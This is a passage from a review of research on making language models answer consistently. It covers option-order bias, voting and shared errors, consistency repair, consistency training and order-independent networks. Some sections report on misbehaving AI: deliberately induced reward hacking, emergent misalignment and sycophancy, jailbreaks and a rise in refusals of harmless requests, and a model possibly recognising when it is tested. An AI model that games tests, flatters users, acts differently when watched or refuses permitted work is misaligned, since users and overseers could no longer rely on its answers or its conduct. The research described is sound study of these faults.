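The two methods had similar effects on the accuracy gap but not on the flip rate. Prior correction mainly lowered the positional skew, typically by about a third, and left the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining an order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips.

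About two in five of the questions whose answers stopped flipping settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of those cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other, as with Sydney above. More questions settled on the right answer, so accuracy still rose.

Dividing out a preference is risky if the preference reflects knowledge. Zhang tried a similar correction on models that answer questions about pictures, dividing out how often each model favoured particular answers across the whole set. The favoured answers were also more often correct, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.86, and each of the four models got between 2 and 15 fewer answers right after the correction.

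Order voting can also help a recent model. In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) noticed that Claude Sonnet 5 had picked D for 22 of 50 multiple-choice questions about research papers. Chauhan asked each question again with the options in two other orders and took a vote across the three runs. The vote changed four answers, all from wrong to right, and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. Four changes are too few to estimate the benefit, and random variation could explain some of the improvement because Chauhan didn't test a vote over three runs in the original order.

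### Why shared errors defeat a vote

Polling different models should cancel the mistakes that are peculiar to each one. Suppose every model in a panel answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, three models outvote a mistake unless at least two of them make it, so the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Now suppose a common misconception makes every model wrong on the same 10% of questions, and their remaining errors are independent. The vote can never be right more than 90% of the time, however many models join:

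| Models | All errors independent | Half of each model's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 80.0% |

Real models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this agreement, since good models would choose the same correct answer and the key would mark it wrong.

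Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average correlation φ between the errors of k models into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The study's nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli predicted that a panel of independent judges would be right on about 94%, after allowing for some items being harder than others.

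That shortfall may be exaggerated, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. When the models agree with each other but not with a slim human majority, their reading of the sentence may be defensible.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

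P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both models are wrong 20% of the time, they are both wrong on 4% of questions when ρ is 0 and on about 10% when ρ is 0.39. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgments, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than their origin.

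A vote also weights weak and strong models equally. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but when several models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of those models chose the same wrong option.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that choosing among models' answers cannot help when all of them are wrong. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17, so choosing among their answers could score at most 94.8%. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and always choosing a correct answer when there was one would have scored 96.7%. None of the four automatic selection methods Chen tried achieved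 more than a small fraction of that gain.

Polling can still help someone who has several models of similar quality and doesn't know which is best. If one is clearly better, using it alone is usually cheaper and at least as accurate.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Some companies use agreement as a filter, accepting an answer automatically if the model gives it in every version of the question. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, an October 2026 paper, tested this on finance questions with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant details, with three variants of each change. They then scored agreement from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as high:

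| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low agreement | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

An answer with low agreement was almost six times as likely to be wrong as one with high agreement. But about 90% of all cases had high agreement, so 60% of the wrong answers passed the filter. In 77.7% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so more variants of the same kind would probably not have exposed the error.

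Checking one model against the other would also have missed many of these errors. The two models shared 159 stable errors, about 3.5 times the 45 that Zhang and colleagues expected if the models failed independently. Difficult questions would produce some of this overlap even if the models had no misconception in common, but voting fails to correct the shared errors in either case.

### Repairing linked answers

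Asking linked questions can reveal some errors that voting misses. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues found that when two models' written answers both accepted a false claim, they also both accepted the contradictory true claim in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the setting. In the remaining cases, at least one model rejected the true claim, so its answers were wrong but consistent.

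Consistency repair goes further and decides which answers to change. Macaw's three answers about sparrows show how. Suppose the model gives each answer a degree of confidence:

| Answer | Confidence | Total confidence kept if only this answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| A bird has feet | 0.90 | 1.55 |
| A sparrow does not have feet | 0.60 | 1.85 |

Changing any one of the answers removes the contradiction. A program called a constraint solver searches for the consistent set of answers that keeps the most confidence, so it changes the last answer to say that sparrows have feet. If the model had instead been 0.97 confident that sparrows have no feet, the change that lost the least confidence would have been to deny that birds have feet. The answers would then be consistent but less accurate than before.

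*BeliefBank* (2021) applied this idea to an early language model. Its first draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), describes a system that stores the model's answers and uses a solver to flip those that clash with others. The system then queries the model again and includes related stored answers in the prompt. The model would not have these answers if each question came in a new conversation.

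The solver needs a list of which answers conflict. ConCoRD, presented in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), produces this with a separate model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The original model needs no further training, but the best judging model varied with the subject, for reasons that weren't obvious. If the judging model wrongly labels two correct answers as contradictory, the repair can introduce an error.

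A more recent system, described in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), translates each new answer into a logical formula and uses a solver to check it against all the earlier ones. When they conflict, the solver identifies a group of answers that can't all be true. This can catch contradictions like Macaw's. The method works better for a series of questions about one fixed set of facts than for ordinary conversation, where many statements are hard to translate into logic.

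### What the extra queries cost

Combining these procedures multiplies the number of queries. Taking five samples in each of four orders from three models requires 60 queries, and each response may include a long chain of thought. Users can save queries by using the same ones to reduce both random variation and letter preference. For a question with four options, they can do this with eight queries, two in each rotation. Fully rotating a list of 32 options takes at least 32 queries.

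Stopping early also saves queries. Bahuguna drew eight samples and continued to a 64-sample vote only if fewer than 75% of the eight agreed. This used an average of 40 samples per question for one model and 46 for the other, and was almost as accurate as always drawing 64.

*Bits or permutations?*, published in November 2026, compares the cost of extra orders with the cost of storing a model's weights more precisely. People who run a model on their own computer often round its weights from 16 bits to fewer, which reduces the data the computer has to read for each answer. The researchers measured cost by that amount of data, with one answer from the 16-bit model as the unit:

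| Bits per weight | Orders averaged | Cost | Accuracy, Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 4.00 | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |

Rounding to 6 bits lost no accuracy, so the computation this saved was best used to ask in more orders. Two orders at 6 bits did better than four orders at 4 bits and took less computation. For both 16-bit models, going from one order to two gave more than half of the gain from using four.

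Both models are very small and the researchers only simulated the rounding, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to larger models. The measure also leaves out some expenses, delays and savings. A computer that processes all four orders together reads the weights only once, so the extra orders add almost nothing by this measure. Customers of commercial chatbots usually can't choose the precision, and they pay for each query or wait longer for the answer.

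The models' answers still depended on the order of the options after averaging over four rotations. When the researchers reversed the list and averaged over its four rotations, the 16-bit Qwen3-1.7B changed its answer on 15% of questions. Every option still appeared once at each letter, so a simple preference for certain letters can't explain these changes.

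## Trials of further training and of order-independent networks

Prompting and voting don't change a model's weights. Developers can also train a model to answer consistently, so that users don't need extra queries, or build a network whose answer cannot depend on the order of the options.

Ordinary training scores each answer on its own, so it does little to discourage contradictions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is why contradictions persist even in the largest models. Suppose a chatbot praises an essay to a user who says they like it, and criticises the same essay to a user who says they dislike it. A rater who sees only one of the conversations may find nothing wrong, because noticing the contradiction requires comparing the two replies.

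### Rewarding answers that fit together

Pres and colleagues propose scoring groups of answers as well. A developer chooses related questions and a rule that links their answers. Paraphrases should get the same answer, for example, while a claim and its denial should get opposite ones. The score φ is 0 if the model's answers obey the rule and −1 if they break it. Consistency training then maximises

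ordinary objective + λ × average φ,

where the ordinary objective rewards correct or helpful answers, and λ sets the weight given to consistency.

The first term is needed because a model can be consistent without being accurate or helpful. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia in two wordings. It says Canberra 90% of the time in the first wording and 60% in the second, and otherwise says Sydney. Its answers differ in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of pairs, so the average φ is −0.42. Raising the second figure to 90% improves the score to −0.18. But a model that always says Sydney scores 0, the best possible result, and so does one that always declines to answer. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend training for accuracy and helpfulness as well, or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour.

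A developer can use φ as a reward in reinforcement learning. A simpler method is to sample many answers, keep the groups that obey the rule, and fine-tune the model on those.

Critics might object that this only moves the difficulty to writing the rules and finding the related questions. Pres and colleagues reply that language models can judge whether two answers agree, because this is much easier than writing a good answer. That seems right for questions about capital cities, but Faghih and colleagues found that about one in thirteen of their reworded arithmetic problems may not have matched the original. Training on mismatched pairs would penalize a model for answering both questions correctly.

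Pres and colleagues concede that too much consistency could stop a model from adapting to its user when it should, and they don't want models to be perfectly consistent. They also discuss the safety objection that strong pressure to behave consistently might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it. They answer that a model that describes its own behaviour reliably should be easier to oversee, but they have no experiment that settles the matter.

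More broadly, they hope that consistency will generalise. Fine-tuning on a limited set of instructions taught models to follow many other kinds of instructions, so training on a few consistency rules might also teach a model to respect others. Trials of particular methods give some evidence on this.

### Training a model to ignore a hint

Sycophancy is a natural target, because a model often answers correctly until the user suggests something else. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of using a model's own good answers to correct its bad ones. The first works on outputs:

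1. Take a clean question, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5", and record the model's answer.
2. Add a misleading hint, such as a remark that a maths expert usually answers B.
3. Fine-tune the model to give its recorded answer to the version with the hint.

The second method works on activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. The researchers recorded these lists while the original model read the clean question. They then trained the model to reproduce them when it read the version with the hint, by minimising

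average over layers and tokens of ‖h(hint) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h₀(clean) is a token's list in the original model and h(hint) is its list in the model under training. They applied this only to the text that both prompts shared at the end, because training on all positions made the model unstable. If the hint comes before the question, the tokens of the question can pick it up through causal attention, and the training teaches them to disregard it.

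Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations could work. They copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, as it read prompts with hints. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations of only one layer raised the figure to 65%.

They trained on questions from three benchmarks and tested on MMLU. The first three columns of figures show how often a model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the last three show its accuracy without any hint:

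| Model | Avoided, before | Avoided, output training | Avoided, activation training | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, output training | Accuracy, activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
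| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods improved the Gemma models by roughly 10 to 15 points and mostly left their general knowledge intact. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model in the trial, had less room to improve and gained much less. Activation training also lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

The target answers need to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues instead fine-tuned Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it accepted more of the wrong suggestions than before.

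The two kinds of training also worked differently inside the network. In Gemma 3 4B, output training made the answers to the two prompts more alike but moved their activations further apart. A model can therefore learn to give matching answers without processing the prompts in the same way.

The test questions were new, but as in training, the user suggested an answer before the model had given one. Yao and colleagues found that models respond differently when a user objects to an answer they have already given. So this trial doesn't show that the trained models would give in less often to such objections.

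In a separate trial, the researchers applied both methods to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. Output training cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, and its effect extended to types of disguise that were not in the training. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful, and the share it answered on one test fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

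The method trains a model to reproduce its recorded answer to the clean question, so it also teaches the model to repeat any mistake in that answer. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues removed prompts to which the model had responded badly even when they weren't disguised. A developer can't filter factual questions as easily without an answer key.

### Learning from a Bayesian model and from outcomes

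Other trials aim at a model's probabilities. Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how to change a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose half of all travellers care mainly about price and half about speed. A traveller picks a cheap, slow flight, which price-minded travellers would do 80% of the time and speed-minded ones 30%. The chance that this traveller is price-minded is now

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%.

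According to Andrews's summary, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models failed to apply the rule correctly. They then fine-tuned models on the predictions of a program that applies it, and performance improved dramatically. The tests involved recommendations and shopping, according to *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026).

Training a model on a program's predictions avoids noise that the true answers contain. In the example, the program would recommend another cheap flight. If this traveller is one of the 27% who care about speed, the true answer trains the model to recommend a fast flight even though the evidence favoured a cheap one. Such cases would average out over enough examples, but the program's predictions don't introduce this noise at all. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as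 Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* and found that only training on the program's predictions led to nearly Bayesian behaviour.

The researchers also looked inside the networks and found quantities from Bayes' rule in the middle layers of the model trained on the program's predictions. The model used these quantities to some extent when it made a recommendation. When the researchers exchanged them between the two models, part of the advantage transferred too. This suggests that the model had learned something about weighing evidence as well as how to imitate the program's answers.

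Andrews reports that the gains in Qiu and colleagues' trial carried over to new tasks. This is good evidence that training can improve how a model updates its beliefs, but not that the probabilities it gives for rain and no rain now add up to 100%, which is a separate requirement.

Chandak and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing that kind of transfer. Andrews reports that they trained a model by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts, and that its forecasts then offered less arbitrage on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, though nobody had trained it to be consistent. This is expected if the reward is a measure like the Brier score, because incoherence always adds to the total squared error. Training a model to forecast more accurately may therefore also make it more coherent.

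### Axioms as penalties

Andrews proposes using the axioms of rational choice in training. A program would generate betting or shopping problems, collect the model's responses, calculate how badly they break the axioms, and use that number as a penalty. Nobody would have to supply correct answers, and a model whose responses didn't break the axioms would pass any other test of the same standard on those responses.

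The penalty would be the arbitrage profit for probabilities and 1 minus the efficiency index for purchases. That index can miss a violation when a rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that this has zero probability if prices are drawn at random from a continuous range and the chooser always spends the whole budget.

A third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model can buy tickets that each pay $3, either if it rains or if it stays dry, and the weather forecast is the same in both weeks:

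| | Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $16 | $2 | $1 | 6 rain, 4 dry |
| Week 2 | $32 | $1 | $2 | 8 rain, 12 dry |

The model's purchases pass the ordinary test, because the second basket would have cost $28 in week 1, more than the budget. But each week the model buys more of whichever ticket is more expensive. For someone who maximises expected utility and values each extra dollar no more than the last, this makes sense only if that ticket is at least twice as likely to pay as the other. So the purchases imply that rain is more likely than dry weather in week 1 and less likely in week 2. In both weeks the smaller purchase is two thirds of the larger, which gives a penalty of 1/3. If the two purchases were nearly equal, the penalty would be close to zero.

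Andrews proposed these penalties but did not train a model with them. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy them and still have terrible beliefs and goals, so developers would need other training as well. The choice of axioms also matters, because the third penalty would discourage a model from preferring known risks to unknown ones, which some people consider sensible caution.

Dragonevskiy has tried something close to the first penalty on small models. In the first trial, he trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer factual questions and penalised it by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from its probabilities for a claim and its negation, or for the same claim in two question formats. These profits fell sharply, but two of the four runs collapsed, and the model did no better than chance on simple chains of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model could either give every claim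 a 50% chance or give extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

Training on facts had been part of the objective all along, so it wasn't enough to reward accuracy somewhere. In the next trial, Dragonevskiy added a Brier score on the very claims that the bettor used, wherever their truth was known. The averages over ten runs were:

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts, betting penalty and Brier score |
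|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on a claim and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across two question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit on transitivity, which the penalty did not cover | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Transitivity here means that if one mountain is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first must be higher than the third. Training on facts alone made the model less coherent on this rule, while training with the penalty made it more coherent than before any training, even though the penalty did not cover transitivity. But the first trial also included the rule for "and", which the penalty did not cover either, and the model ended up no more coherent on that rule than it had started.

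Training with the Brier score alone, without the betting penalty, reduced the profit on negation to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit across formats, so the improvement across formats came from the penalty. The recipe was less stable in a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs ended with only 51% accuracy on new facts.

### When training makes a fault more consistent

If a model's usual behaviour is bad, training it to agree with itself may make it worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways:

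- Reward hacking, or scoring well on a test without doing the task, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, for example on risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlations, such as rating a restaurant by whether its review mentions ambiance.
- Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, such as the claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)

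They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five of them, the model produced its own training text, for instance by answering three times and keeping the answer it considered most probable, or by revising its own draft. The other two were the output and activation methods that Irpan and colleagues had tested. The last two columns show the average change in how often the model misbehaved, over 20 runs each:

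| Fault | Share of all runs in which it became rarer | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The methods that nearly always reduced reward hacking usually made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani suggest that this is because sycophancy is the more stable fault. A model can cheat on a test in many ways, such as repeating a question or guessing the test cases, so its bad answers have little in common and training toward agreement weakens them. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, which training toward agreement reinforces.

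As evidence, they compared the training text that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts. The two models' texts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the comparison measures how much two models agree, not how stable one model's answers are.

Africa and Mani also considered a simpler mechanism. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its answers, and when choosing among three answers it always picks a flattering one if there is one. At least one of the three will be flattering 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³), so the training text will contain far more flattery than the model's ordinary answers. They prove that choosing the highest-scoring answer increases a fault if answers with more of the fault tend to score higher, and reduces it if they tend to score lower.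 But in most of their tests the scores were only weakly related to the fault, and generating a single answer and keeping it often worked as well.

In a control experiment where the models trained on their own most likely answers, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and sycophancy barely changed. So retraining a model on its own text can weaken its less stable faults even without a consistency rule, while the increase in sycophancy seems to require the added step of choosing or revising answers. But that doesn't explain why output and activation training also increased sycophancy, since neither involves choosing among answers.

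These results don't contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models mostly answered well when the prompt contained no hint. Africa and Mani point out that their own models were already sycophantic, so even the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. This is a little puzzling when the clean prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor and expresses no opinion, although a model trained only to confirm answers might reply with approval anyway.

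The warning is weaker for ordinary chatbots. Africa and Mani created the faults on purpose, tested sycophancy only on one kind of arithmetic, and used other language models to judge many of the answers. In Llama models that had not yet learned from human feedback, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points. In the versions that had, it made almost no difference (−0.2). In the largest models, which they ran only once in each condition, reward hacking increased instead of falling. Developers can't assume that an improvement on one fault will carry over to another, so Africa and Mani sensibly advise them to test for both after consistency training.

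### Networks that cannot use the order of options

Training can reduce a model's sensitivity to order but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it. Averaging over every possible order does eliminate it but takes many runs, whereas a suitably designed network needs only one. Researchers have built such networks for language models and for decision models such as Jev, which choose from a list of options without writing text.

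In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten decision models in November 2026. They gave each model every question in as many orders as the question had options, so that each option appeared once in each position. On difficult knowledge questions, the share that a model answered correctly in every order was between 13.5% and 64.2% lower than its average accuracy. The gap was larger when questions had more options. For OpenAI's decision model, the share answered correctly in every order was 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options, but only 44.2% with 151.

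The design they recommend is called tree attention. It blocks each option from drawing on the others, which ordinary causal attention would allow, and gives all options the same starting position number:

| Part of the prompt | Position number | What it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | Starts at 1 | Earlier words of the question |
| Canberra | Starts just after the question | The question and itself |
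| Sydney | Starts just after the question | The question and itself |
| Final token | The same in every order | Everything |

Swapping Canberra and Sydney does not change how the network represents either one, because each representation is independent of the other option and of list order. The final token combines these representations in a weighted sum, which has the same value whatever the order of its terms. Each option must therefore receive the same probability wherever it appears, apart from rounding.

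An order-independent network can't compare the options while it is representing them, so it has to compare them at the final token. This makes an option such as "none of the other answers" hard to interpret, because the network represents it without seeing the rest. The design also discards order when the order matters, as in a scale from "very poor" to "very good", unless the wording makes the order clear.

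Liu and colleagues compared tree attention with other remedies by building them all on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The "drop" is the average accuracy minus the share of questions that the model answered correctly in every order they tried, and both columns are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
| Prior correction | 67.9% | 12.5 points |
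| Training twice on the data, in new orders | 68.6% | 9.8 points |
| Averaging over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points |
| Shortlisting options, then averaging over rotations | 68.5% | 0 |
| Representing options without the question | 60.5% | 0 |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention during training | 67.9% | 0 |

Prior correction, which divides out a general preference for certain positions, made the results worse here. Liu and colleagues infer that the bias varies from question to question, so a single correction can't work for all of them. Shortlisting was as effective as tree attention at removing the effect of order and was slightly more accurate, but it processed 14 to 32 times as much text.

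The method that represents options without the question has low accuracy, which shows that the question matters more to an option's representation than the other options do. On questions with a negation, such as "Which of these is not a mammal?", that model answered only 44.4% correctly, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. Tree attention lets each option draw on the question but not on the other options, and this restriction seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on these benchmarks.

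After four passes through the data, shuffling the options during training removed about a third of the drop, which was 14.2 points with fixed orders and 9.5 with new ones. The table shows almost no benefit from shuffling, but its comparison isn't quite fair because the shuffled versions also saw the same questions more than once, which by itself made a model more sensitive to order.

A smaller trial from the same month found a similar effect. Khan and Logesh L (2026), in *Maya a1*, put 951 questions in several orders to Laya, an open decision model:

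| Version of Laya | Flip rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned, options in a fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned, options shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuned, options in parallel | 0.5% | 86.0% |

The last version resembles tree attention, since its options share position numbers and can't attend to one another. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, probably because a model that is more often right has fewer near-ties to flip. Shuffling then removed about a third of the remaining flips, and the parallel layout removed nearly all of them. A language model wrote the questions and their answers, and Khan and Logesh L kept only the questions it answered consistently, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of performance on harder material.

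Tree attention also worked in a model with 4 billion parameters, which answered 74.3% of questions correctly in every order. The best rival of similar size had a higher average accuracy, 78.9%, but answered 72.7% correctly in every order. The difference between 74.3% and 72.7% could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues used one family of models and one training recipe, and some newer kinds of network would need their own version of the design.

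The guarantee covers only the order of the options. A network with tree attention may still change its answer when someone rewords the question or moves a document within it, and its probabilities for a claim and its denial need not add up to 100%. The network also requires software that marks where each option begins and ends, so the design is most useful to companies that automate choices among fixed options.
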